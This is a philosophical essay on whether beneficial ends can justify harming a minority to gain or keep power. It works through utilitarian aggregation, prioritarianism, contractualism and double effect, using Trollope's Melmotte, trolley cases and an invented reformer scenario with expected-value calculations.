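# Whether Good Ends Can Justify Harming a Minority in the Pursuit of Power

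## The question and the argument for sacrifice

People who take or keep great power have often defended harming a smaller group as necessary for giving a larger one a better life. This defence raises an old question in moral philosophy, whether good ends can justify harmful means. In politics, the person who weighs the harm against the benefit usually stands to gain power from the answer, which complicates the question. In this report, "minority" means the smaller group that bears the harm, whether or not its members share a religion or an ethnic origin.

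Anthony Trollope has a character defend harming some people for the good of many in *The Way We Live Now*, a novel of London high society that came out in 1874 and 1875, according to EBSCO's *The Way We Live Now by Anthony Trollope*. Its dominant figure is Augustus Melmotte, a financier who promotes a railway between California and Mexico. In chapter 30, which The Victorian Web reproduces, Lady Carbury discusses him with a journalist, Mr. Booker. She asks whether a man who creates belief is not a benefactor, if belief alone can turn a thing into a boon to humanity. Booker wonders whether he may do so at the expense of truth. "At the expense of anything," she answers. When Booker asks whether she would do evil to produce good, she denies that it is evil. She argues that anyone who drinks a glass of water destroys a thousand living creatures, and that people send ships to sea though men drown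 every year. Melmotte, she says, "may perhaps ruin hundreds", but he may also "create a new world in which millions will be rich and happy".

Lady Carbury has a stake in the matter because her son sits on the railway's board and hopes to marry Melmotte's daughter, and she wants the newspapers to praise the scheme. Literariness' *Analysis of Anthony Trollope's The Way We Live Now* (2025) recounts that Melmotte turns out to have cheated the railway's investors and kills himself while facing prosecution. A novelist can arrange any ending, so Melmotte's fall is no evidence about real financiers. But Harriet's book review, *The Way We Live Now by Anthony Trollope*, quotes Trollope's own explanation that he wrote the novel out of a real fear that people would stop finding dishonesty abominable once it became splendid enough.

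*The Problem of Dirty Hands*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with this scene and contrasts Lady Carbury with those who think that leaders must sometimes do evil but should still call it evil.

### Terms

Lady Carbury reasons like a careless consequentialist. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their consequences are, whether one judges each act by itself or through general rules. A consequentialist deciding whether to break a promise considers how breaking it will affect people from now on, and gives no weight to the promise in itself.

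Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being and counts everyone's equally, so a minister's headache matters as much as a prisoner's equally bad headache. *Types of Utilitarianism* lists impartiality and aggregation among the theory's defining elements. Aggregation means adding different people's gains and losses into one total.

Nobody can foresee everything an act will cause, so some consequentialists judge acts by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A scheme with a 70 per cent chance of gaining 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 70 minus 15, or 55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice's act was wrong,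 though blameless, if judged by its actual results, but right if judged by its likely ones. Under the expected-value standard, a ruler's seizure of power that happened to end well may still have been wrong, because the odds were bad at the time.

Instrumental harm is harm done to some people as a means of benefiting others. Side-effect harm is foreseen but does not help produce the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual illustration, which involves two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians will die too. The number of dead may be the same, but only the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths. Lady Carbury's ships and her glass of water are both cases of side-effect harm, since a voyage doesn't depend on sailors drowning. They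 are poor comparisons for a swindle, which does depend on taking the investors' money.

Concentrated power is power held by one person or a small group that others can no longer check or remove. A president who may lose the next election does not have it, but would gain it by closing the courts and cancelling elections with the army's support.

### Self-defence, punishment, taxation and rationing

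Almost everyone accepts that people may sometimes harm others or impose burdens on them. The familiar cases do not settle whether a minority may be sacrificed, because each depends on a feature that such a sacrifice lacks.

In one case of self-defence, a jealous man is trying to kill a rival, who can survive only by killing him first. Most people think that the rival may do so. The greater good cannot explain why, since one life is lost either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes the attacker as liable to the harm, which means that he has no right against it in the circumstances. He cannot complain about it or claim compensation.

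The entry contrasts the attacker with a workman on a railway side-track. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto the side-track, where it will kill the workman. The defence for turning it is that his death is the lesser evil. But the workman keeps his right not to be killed, so on the standard view the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin. Members of a minority who threaten nobody are in the workman's position. A leader who calls them dangerous is trying to have them treated like the attacker, and that accusation needs its own evidence.

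The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes legal punishment as a burden that an authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending both to burden and to condemn. A government that locks up people it does not suspect of a crime is not punishing them in this sense, even if it calls the practice punishment.

Taxation comes closer, because it takes money from people who have done nothing wrong and often benefits others. But the purpose of a tax is not to burden them, and on one view in the literature on self-defence, taxpayers have a duty to bear the cost, and so have no right against having it imposed. A duty to be held in a prison camp so that a politician can take office is much harder to defend.

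Doctors who ration medicine let some people lose so that more can gain. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* treated this as an imminent problem because severe illness would probably overwhelm health services. The philosopher Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count*, describes a pure case in which one patient needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug, while each of five others needs only a fifth of it. A doctor who treats the five does not use the other patient to save them, since they would have recovered just the same if that patient had never fallen ill. A leader who can rise only by imprisoning people cannot make the same claim, because the plan depends on what happens to the prisoners.

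### The argument in five premises

With those cases set aside, the argument for sacrifice runs as follows.

1. An act is permissible if no alternative has higher expected total well-being.
2. The majority's gain outweighs the minority's loss.
3. The gain is likely enough.
4. No less harmful route to it exists.
5. Those who judge all this are reliable, and will use the power as promised.

Therefore the leader may harm the minority and take power.

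Premise 1 is a utilitarian form of act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences. A surplus of one unit of good would be enough, just as a surplus of a million would, whereas the lesser-evil defence of turning the trolley requires a large disparity between the harms. Some consequentialists reject this premise, including rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the best general rules.

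Premise 2 is about size. To test it, a utilitarian counts a benefit or harm the same whoever receives it, then adds everything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) sets out this procedure, though some philosophers think it is illegitimate to add benefits and harms across different people. Lady Carbury's comparison of hundreds with millions seems to pass the test easily. Her case is weakest on premise 3. She says Melmotte "may" create a new world, which could mean a one-in-two chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

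Premise 4 concerns the alternatives, which have their own chances of success. In the literature on self-defence, a victim who can either kill an attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10 per cent chance, may plausibly kill. If breaking the arm would give a 70 per cent chance, killing starts to look unnecessary. So a less harmful option can count against a more harmful one even if it is less likely to succeed. The political theorist Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that people who foresee harm to others as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up part of the benefit, to reduce it. Under Premise 1, they must do so only if it would raise the expected total.

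Premise 5 gives people a reason to believe premises 2 to 4, the claims about size, likelihood and alternatives. Those claims are true or false whoever makes them, and if they are true, the conclusion follows from them and premise 1 without premise 5. But nobody can look up whether they are true. The leader and the leader's advisers estimate them, often in a hurry and with their own careers at stake, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe the estimates. The second half of premise 5 also bears more directly on the likelihood of the gain, because the majority will not get what the argument offers them if the leader does not use the power as promised.

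### The reformer case

A worked example shows how much the argument depends on each premise. The numbers are all invented, and nobody can measure well-being in units like these.

A reforming leader in a country of 10 million people can take power only by interning 100,000 of them. Each interned person loses 20 units of well-being, whether or not the reforms succeed. Each of the other 9.9 million people gains one unit if the reforms succeed and loses one if they fail.

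The interned lose 2 million units in all. If success is certain, the others gain 9.9 million, and the country comes out 7.9 million units ahead. If success has probability *p*, the expected total is

9.9 million × *p* − 9.9 million × (1 − *p*) − 2 million,

which simplifies to

9.9 million × (2*p* − 1) − 2 million.

This is positive only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than 2 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.202, so the probability of success must be greater than about 0.60.

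| Probability of success | Expected total, in units |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.00 million |
| 0.60 | −0.02 million |
| 0.70 | +1.96 million |
| 0.80 | +3.94 million |
| 0.90 | +5.92 million |
| 1.00 | +7.90 million |

At even odds, the majority's possible gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the certain loss to the interned.

A utilitarian can oppose a plan that benefits most people, because a small group can lose more than a large group gains. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the popular summary of utilitarianism, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", misleading. In the reformer case, 99 people in every 100 benefit if the plan works. But if each prisoner lost more than 99 units from internment instead of 20, the total would fall even if the plan were certain to work, and a utilitarian would have to oppose it.

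A positive total is also not enough by itself. The table compares the plan with doing nothing, while premise 1 compares it with every alternative. Suppose the leader could instead campaign peacefully for the same reforms, with a one in four chance of success and no harm to anyone if the campaign failed. The expected value of that campaign is a quarter of 9.9 million, or about 2.5 million units. Internment would then need a probability of success above about 0.73 to do better, so a leader who put the probability at 0.70 could not justify it by this argument, even though the total in the table is positive.

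Small errors of judgment matter just as much. A leader who believes that the probability of success is 0.75 expects a gain of 2.95 million units. If the true probability is 0.55, the same plan has an expected loss of about one million units. Success also requires three steps. The leader has to win power, then keep the promise to use it for the reforms when nobody can enforce that promise, and the reforms have to work. If each step has an 85 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the overall probability is 0.61, barely above the break-even point. At 80 per cent for each step, it drops to 0.51, and the plan has an expected loss of nearly 1.8 million units.

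## Adding up gains and losses across people

Premise 2 of the argument for sacrifice is that the majority's gain outweighs the minority's loss. In the reformer case, total gains exceed total losses by 7.9 million units if success is certain, but no one person gains that much. Some philosophers conclude that the figure justifies nothing, while others think that refusing to add gains and losses across people would mean caring about some people less than others.

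### The case for adding

Utilitarians start from impartiality. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule consequentialism, the philosopher Brad Hooker finds it hard to resist the idea that everyone is equally important. If one person's relief from pain matters, a second person's equal relief matters just as much, and a government that ignored it would treat that person as worth less.

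Equal concern doesn't require adding up gains and losses, since a government could also show it by drawing lots or by helping the worst off first. The economist John Harsanyi offered a more rigorous argument for adding in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it using an example with two people, Ann and Bob, and some fruit.

Harsanyi assumed that judgments about what is good for a person, and about what is good overall, follow expected utility theory. This means that one can compare any two prospects consistently and assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. He also assumed that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and that if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex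 ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose that a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get one they dislike. Compare a toss that decides which one of them gets the liked fruit, while the other gets the disliked one. Ann has an even chance either way, and so does Bob, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Setting the value of the outcome in which neither gets a liked fruit at zero gives

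½ × V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ × V(Ann only) + ½ × V(Bob only).

The value of pleasing both is therefore the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If it also doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility goes on the same scale.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need something they cannot share. On Harsanyi's assumptions, giving it to Ann outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. Anyone who agrees has to reject Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory which says that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes how they compare. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that losing a fair toss is a better outcome for Bob than never having a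 chance. This answer saves the theorem only if how people come to lose counts as part of how well off they are. It would then matter whether a leader who plans to intern 100,000 people chooses them by lot or by ancestry, even if each would lose the same 20 units in the camps.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians take a way of choosing that makes sense only for one person and apply it to a whole society. Robert Nozick made a similar charge in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Nozick argued that there are only individual people, each with one life, and no social being that gives something up for its own good. He used this point to defend rights against being used for others' benefit, but it also casts doubt on whether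 gains and losses can be added across people at all.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's example of two people sitting side by side, each with a toothache of intensity *x*. One may say that the room contains 2*x* of pain, but nobody in it feels 2*x*.

A utilitarian can agree with Lewis that no one feels both toothaches, and still think two are worse than one because there are two people to care about. In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) directs the charge of ignoring the separateness of persons at opponents of aggregation instead. He argues that if separate people have independent value, then torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, other things being equal. In *Two dogmas of deontology*, Norcross (2009) complains that critics often make the charge against utilitarians but rarely explain it.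 He divides it into two objections, arguing that one is untenable and the other relies on distinctions that almost all consequentialists reject.

These replies show that adding up gains and losses doesn't depend on confusing who feels what. But Rawls and Nozick have a point about compensation. The dentist's patient gets healthier teeth in return for the pain, whereas the people in the reformer's camps get nothing. A utilitarian has to hold that a large enough gain to others can justify an uncompensated loss. A doctor who gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of one accepts such a loss too, so doing so cannot always be wrong. Still, the lack of compensation is a reason to consider who bears the losses, and how large each one is, before relying on the total.

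### Priority to the worse off

One way to do so is to keep adding but give some people's gains and losses extra weight. Hooker imagines a society with one group of 10,000 people and another of 100,000, and compares two ways of arranging it.

| Arrangement | Each of the 10,000 | Each of the 100,000 | Plain total | Total if the smaller group counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 1,050,000 |
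| More equal | 8 | 9 | 980,000 | 1,300,000 |

The plain total is 30,000 units higher under the unequal arrangement, yet many people would think the more equal one better. If they think so because they value equality in itself, they should also see something good in bringing everyone down to 1, which would leave a total of only 110,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of making everyone blind so that all have equal sight. People who see nothing good in that may care about the worse off rather than about equality. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

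If the smaller group's well-being counts five times as much as the larger group's, the more equal arrangement ranks well ahead. Any weight above about 1.43 is enough to reverse the ranking, because the more equal arrangement gives the smaller group 70,000 more units and the larger group 100,000 fewer.

In the reformer case, the weight on the minority's losses has to be much larger. If success is certain, the majority gains 9.9 million units and the minority loses 2 million, so the minority's losses must count 4.95 times as much to cancel the gain. If the probability of success is only 0.70, the majority's expected gain drops to 3.96 million, and a weight of 1.98 is enough to cancel it.

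Hooker worries that there seems to be no principled way to choose between such weights, such as a multiplier of two or one of ten, and that giving extra weight to some people's well-being may contradict the impartiality that made adding attractive. Harsanyi's theorem helps somewhat with the choice. As the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, the utilities in the theorem need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, then two people at 5 units each are better than one at 10 and one at 0, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the same curve determines how cautious people should be with their own well-being. With the square root, a person should refuse an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing it all. Someone who thinks this refusal sensible, and who accepts Harsanyi's other assumptions, should also give priority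 to the worse off.

The square root gives moderate priority to the worse off. Suppose that everyone in the reformer's country starts at 20 units and that internment takes a person down to zero. The minority's loss then counts about twice as much per unit as the majority's gain. The gains from internment still outweigh the losses if success is certain, but the probability of success needed to break even rises from about 0.60 to 0.71. A prioritarian needs a much steeper curve to reject the plan even when success is certain.

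Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off, whatever the size of their group. If the interned started 30 units above everyone else, they would still be better off than the others after losing 20, and their losses would count for less than the majority's gains. A leader who wants to use this reasoning therefore has a motive to describe the minority as privileged.

### Whether the numbers count

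Taurek rejected adding up losses across people, even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. In his example, a scarce drug can save either one patient or five others, and he would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) summarises his reason as being that what matters is the loss to each person, which is no larger when more people suffer the same loss. The paper accepts that this may be true but objects that the losses of the four additional people should surely count for something.

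Taurek also argued from a case in which bystanders can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs the argument as follows. The owner of the arm may save it rather than the life. The bystanders must have the same duties as the owner, so they cannot have a duty to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between the owner and the bystanders could undermine the argument. One obvious difference is that the owner would lose an arm by saving the life, while the bystanders would lose nothing.

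Lawlor points out in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that a person can agree with Taurek that equal chances have value without agreeing that the number of people doesn't matter. If numbers never mattered, premise 2 would fail, but we would also lose the usual reason for sending the only rescue ship to a thousand drowning people instead of to one.

T. M. Scanlon tried to avoid that result without allowing small benefits to add up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on a worker named Jones, who is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

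Scanlon's explanation is contractualism, the view that an act is right if one can justify it to each person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football but cannot complain on behalf of a billion others. Jones has a stronger complaint than any single viewer, so he should be helped. Scanlon does let numbers break ties. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, as when rescuers can save either one person or two, they should save the larger group. Other contractualists have doubted that his theory allows this step, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to make numbers matter while still justifying each choice to individuals.

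Tie-breaking doesn't help when the harms are serious but unequal. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both judgments. It adds up claims but leaves out any that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, counts a claim as too weak if one couldn't sympathise with a person who put it ahead of the strongest competing one. One can sympathise with somebody who would rather avoid lifelong paralysis than save a stranger's life, but not with somebody who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Philosophers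 call views of this kind limited or partial aggregation.

The reformer's total leaves out the size of each person's gain, which matters on Voorhoeve's principle. A gain of 9.9 million units could mean one unit for each of 9.9 million people or 20 units for each of 495,000 people. A utilitarian considers these equally good. On Voorhoeve's principle, the one-unit gains may not count at all against 20-unit losses, in which case premise 2 fails even if success is certain. The 20-unit gains do count, and 495,000 of them outweigh 100,000 equal losses. A reformer who would end a famine therefore has a much better case than one who would make almost everybody slightly richer. Even then, a leader who harms people needs a further justification, because Voorhoeve's principle concerns whom to help.

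### Many small gains against a few grave losses

Alastair Norcross argues that enough small gains can outweigh a death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, considers a vast number of people with minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. For a consequentialist, the answer depends on whether the world with the headaches is worse than the world with the death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, adds an argument meant to persuade everyone else as well:

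1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.
3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people each have the headache.

The risks in step 1 would kill five people on average, and many people accept a tiny risk of death to get rid of a headache, for example by driving to the pharmacy. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these comparisons or deny that "better than" always carries over from one comparison to the next. Both options are hard to accept, though a contractualist can question step 1 because each of the five million has only a very weak complaint, while the person who dies has a very strong one.

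Parfit's argument about repeated choices also challenges people who refuse to add gains and losses across people. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses a choice between sparing one person, Bob, a year of pain and sparing a million others a minute each. Helping Bob seems right. But suppose that a million and one people each face a year of pain, and that a rescuer makes the same choice for each of them in turn. Everyone avoids a year of pain but suffers a million separate minutes of it, about 1.9 years, so the choices together leave everyone worse off even though each one seemed kind. An opponent of adding can reply that whether one such choice is right depends on how many others people make.

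Everyone in Parfit's repeated case both gives and receives, whereas the interned in the reformer's case only lose. Refusing to add gains and losses across people is therefore bad for everyone in Parfit's case. The situation of the interned would resemble it if the country made thousands of such trade-offs and each citizen had an equal chance of being on the losing side.

Joe Horton has made the most detailed objections to limited aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates one of them with hospital wards. Suppose that five lost limbs outweigh a death, that a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, and that no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. A hospital that can help only one ward at a time should then save five limbs instead of a life, and a thousand fingers instead of a hundred people from paraplegia. But if administrators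 merge the wards, the hospital has to choose between saving the life and preventing the paraplegia, or saving the limbs and the fingers. Hart thinks that it must then save the life and prevent the paraplegia, which reverses both earlier decisions even though no patient's condition has changed.

Some versions of limited aggregation avoid this by saving the limbs and fingers, but Hart finds their results far worse. These versions favour one dying patient over a thousand people who will each lose a finger. But if a hundred people facing paraplegia join the dying patient's side, and only five people facing the loss of a limb join the other, these versions save the limbs and fingers instead. Hart rejects them and accepts that combining groups can reverse a result. Similarly, a second bookend is worth more when it completes a pair, and a football team of better individual players can lose to one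 that plays well together.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases involving tiny risks to argue that no adequate partial view is possible. Wu explains the argument in *Aggregation and Reductio*, using "a zillion" for any enormous number. It seems right to cure one person's headache at a one-in-a-zillion risk of somebody else's death, but wrong to cure a zillion headaches by killing one person. Yet someone could cure a zillion headaches one at a time, each time giving one more person a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner dies. After the last cure, every ticket has been given out, so curing the headaches kills one person.

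Wu shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. On Monday a rescuer can save two lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or one life. A rescuer who follows the partial view each day saves 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

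Wu defends partial aggregation by denying that a series of individually right choices must add up to a right result. People already have to deny a similar claim about reasonable choices. Someone who is torn between coffee and tea may reasonably choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have given that person the same two drinks plus two dollars.

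These arguments show that anyone who claims small gains can never outweigh grave losses has to give up an attractive principle about combining groups or repeating choices. They do not prove that the gains outweigh the losses in any particular political plan. A utilitarian should accept that 9.9 million one-unit gains could outweigh 100,000 internments, if the estimates are right. Someone who accepts the Transmitter Room verdict has good reason to reject that conclusion, and can do so without contradiction by accepting the drawbacks that Hart and Wu describe.

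### Risk and unknown victims

Most policies harm people whom nobody can name beforehand. A government that builds a motorway can expect deaths on it, and if a single death outweighed any number of shorter journeys, the government could never justify building one. Contractualists therefore need an account of risk. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) proposes ex ante contractualism, which compares each person's prospects at the time of the decision. On this view, a complaint about a risk of death is weaker than a complaint about certain death, in proportion to how unlikely the death is.

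Rüger explains the proposal through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of three vaccines:

- The disabling vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors can already name, because of their genes.

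Frick treats the chancy vaccine and the selective one very differently, although both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child named Ann, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The disabling vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the chancy vaccine 9.99, so anyone choosing purely for Ann's sake would take the chancy one. The same is true for every other child. If the government chooses the chancy vaccine, it can tell each family, whatever happens, that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. If it chooses the selective vaccine, it cannot say this to the families of the 1,000 named children, because those children would have lived with the disabling one. Frick would therefore choose the chancy vaccine over the disabling one, and the disabling one over the selective one.

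The reformer case changes in the same way if nobody knows who will go to the camps. Suppose that success is certain and a lottery among all 10 million citizens will pick the 100,000. Each citizen has a 99 per cent chance of gaining one unit and a 1 per cent chance of losing 20, so each has an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.20, or 0.79 units. The leader could tell every citizen that the plan improves their prospects. If the leader interns a known minority instead, the total is still 7.9 million units, but 100,000 people face a certain loss of 20, and the leader has nothing comparable to tell them. In practice, a leader who needs to intern particular opponents cannot leave the choice to a lottery. Holding a lottery would also not be enough to answer a person who claims a right not to be used in this way.

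*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* also defends priority for identified victims, arguing that contractualists owe justification to actual individuals, and a merely possible victim may not turn out to be one. But the difference between known and unknown victims is less sharp than this suggests. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that no act is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. The named minority in the reformer's plan also faces only a risk, although a very high one.

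Rüger argues that Frick's ex ante contractualism lets adding across people back in. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, and someone must choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. Shooting at the one box will kill the person inside. Shooting at the other 25 will leave each of those people slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the single box, a contractualist saves Zeta. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the single box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism then requires letting him kill the person in the single box, so whether that person lives depends on whether the boxes are opaque. With 20 hostages instead of 26, it would require saving that person even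 if the boxes were opaque.

A political leader could exploit the same feature by avoiding knowledge of who will suffer. Frick's view partly answers this problem. He thinks a government may use a vaccine that will fail some children, even if a very expensive test is the only way to identify them, because there are justifiable limits on what it must spend to find out. A leader who could easily learn which villages a dam will flood, but chooses not to, cannot appeal to those limits.

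Frick admits that his view sometimes protects known victims too strongly. In one case, the money for rescuing a trapped miner could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner, who faces certain death. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, but the trapped miner would still have the strongest complaint. Frick thinks that if the number of other miners is large enough, the rescuers should let him die, and that contractualists need a further principle about people's well-being in general to explain why. Rüger replies that if contractualists bring in that principle whenever their theory's verdicts seem wrong, the theory itself contributes little.

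Justifying a risk to everyone beforehand also does not settle what society owes the people who turn out to be unlucky. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why they should be compensated. If the reformer's lottery was in every citizen's interest when the leader announced it, that fact alone does not entitle the 100,000 losers to anything when they leave the camps.

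## Harming people as a means

Suppose the reformer's figures are right and the majority's gains outweigh the minority's losses. The argument for sacrifice still depends on premise 1, that an act is permissible if no alternative has higher expected total well-being. Deontologists reject that premise. They think some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than any alternative, and they call a prohibition on such an act a constraint. A constraint against killing innocent people, for example, rules out killing one to save five.

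### Four cases

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. The culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by causing one death. Yet Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing.

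H. J. McCloskey had used a similar case against utilitarians in 1957. His sheriff can frame an innocent black man for a rape and so prevent riots that would probably cost lives, or can look for the real culprit and let the riots happen. An official who frames someone also corrupts justice, but that cannot be the whole explanation for the horror, because Foot found it just as horrifying to imagine a private person killing an innocent man and passing him off as the criminal.

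Foot herself explained the cases by distinguishing the duty not to injure people (a negative duty) from the duty to help them (a positive duty). The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, and his duty to rescue the hostages is weaker than his duty not to kill.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) made this explanation harder to accept by replacing the driver with a bystander who can turn the trolley. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so turning the trolley means injuring one person to help five, just as the judge would. Yet Thomson reported that everybody she asked thought it permissible to turn it. She contrasted the bystander with a transplant surgeon, in a case quoted in Futility Closet's *The Greater Good* (2011). Two patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart.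 A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and he refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs. Almost everyone thinks that the surgeon must not operate. The bystander and the surgeon face the same numbers and the same conflict between helping and injuring, so the difference between them must lie in how the one death relates to the five rescues. Thomson decided in 2008 that the bystander should not turn the trolley after all, which removes the puzzle but requires a verdict that most people reject.

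Bernard Williams's 1973 case is about responsibility for what other people do. Jim, a traveller, comes across a captain whose men are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. He objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious because they give no special weight to whether Jim or the captain does the killing.

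Jim's case is a poor guide to the reformer's because Jim's victim would also die anyway, while the reformer's minority would have gone on living in freedom. Foot thought it reasonable to save some people when all would otherwise die, and she saw it as a strong objection to absolute bans on killing that they apply even then.

### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that nobody may treat other people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the journey and earns a fare.

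The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a modern version of the ban, the Means Principle, which gives people a right not to have their bodies, labour or talents used to produce good results without their consent. A simple test is whether the plan would still work if the victim were absent. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the workman on the side-track had never existed, but the surgeon would have no organs to transplant if the young man had never come to the clinic. The Means Principle therefore permits turning the trolley and forbids the operation. It also forbids framing the innocent man, since the mob needs somebody to blame.

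Thomson's Loop case challenges this test. The side-track now curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the workman's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley now uses him, although he dies in the same way as before. In *What a way to go*, a humorous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the workman sensibly asks why his would-be killer was willing to kill him when his death seemed pointless but has second thoughts now that it would save five people. Defenders of the principle can reply that a right against being used protects people from a particular kind of treatment, and that a person who never agreed to die for a purpose would find little comfort in his death serving one.

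The Means Principle also doesn't rule out killing people who are simply in the way, because killing them does not use them. The encyclopedia explains that defenders of the principle have to add ordinary consequentialist reasons against killing, and those reasons fail exactly when the killing would do more good.

### The doctrine of double effect

An older explanation of the cases looks at what the agent intends. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they aim only to save their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later version with four conditions, all of which an act with a good and a bad effect has to meet:

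1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Foot's tram driver meets all four conditions. Steering a tram is morally neutral in itself. He wants to save the five, and the one workman's death does nothing to save them. Saving five lives is a serious enough reason to accept one death. The judge fails the second and third conditions, because his plan works only if the innocent man dies. Foot pointed out that if the workman survives by finding a foothold in the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't jump out and attack him with a crowbar, but if the innocent man survives the hanging, the judge has to find another way of killing him.

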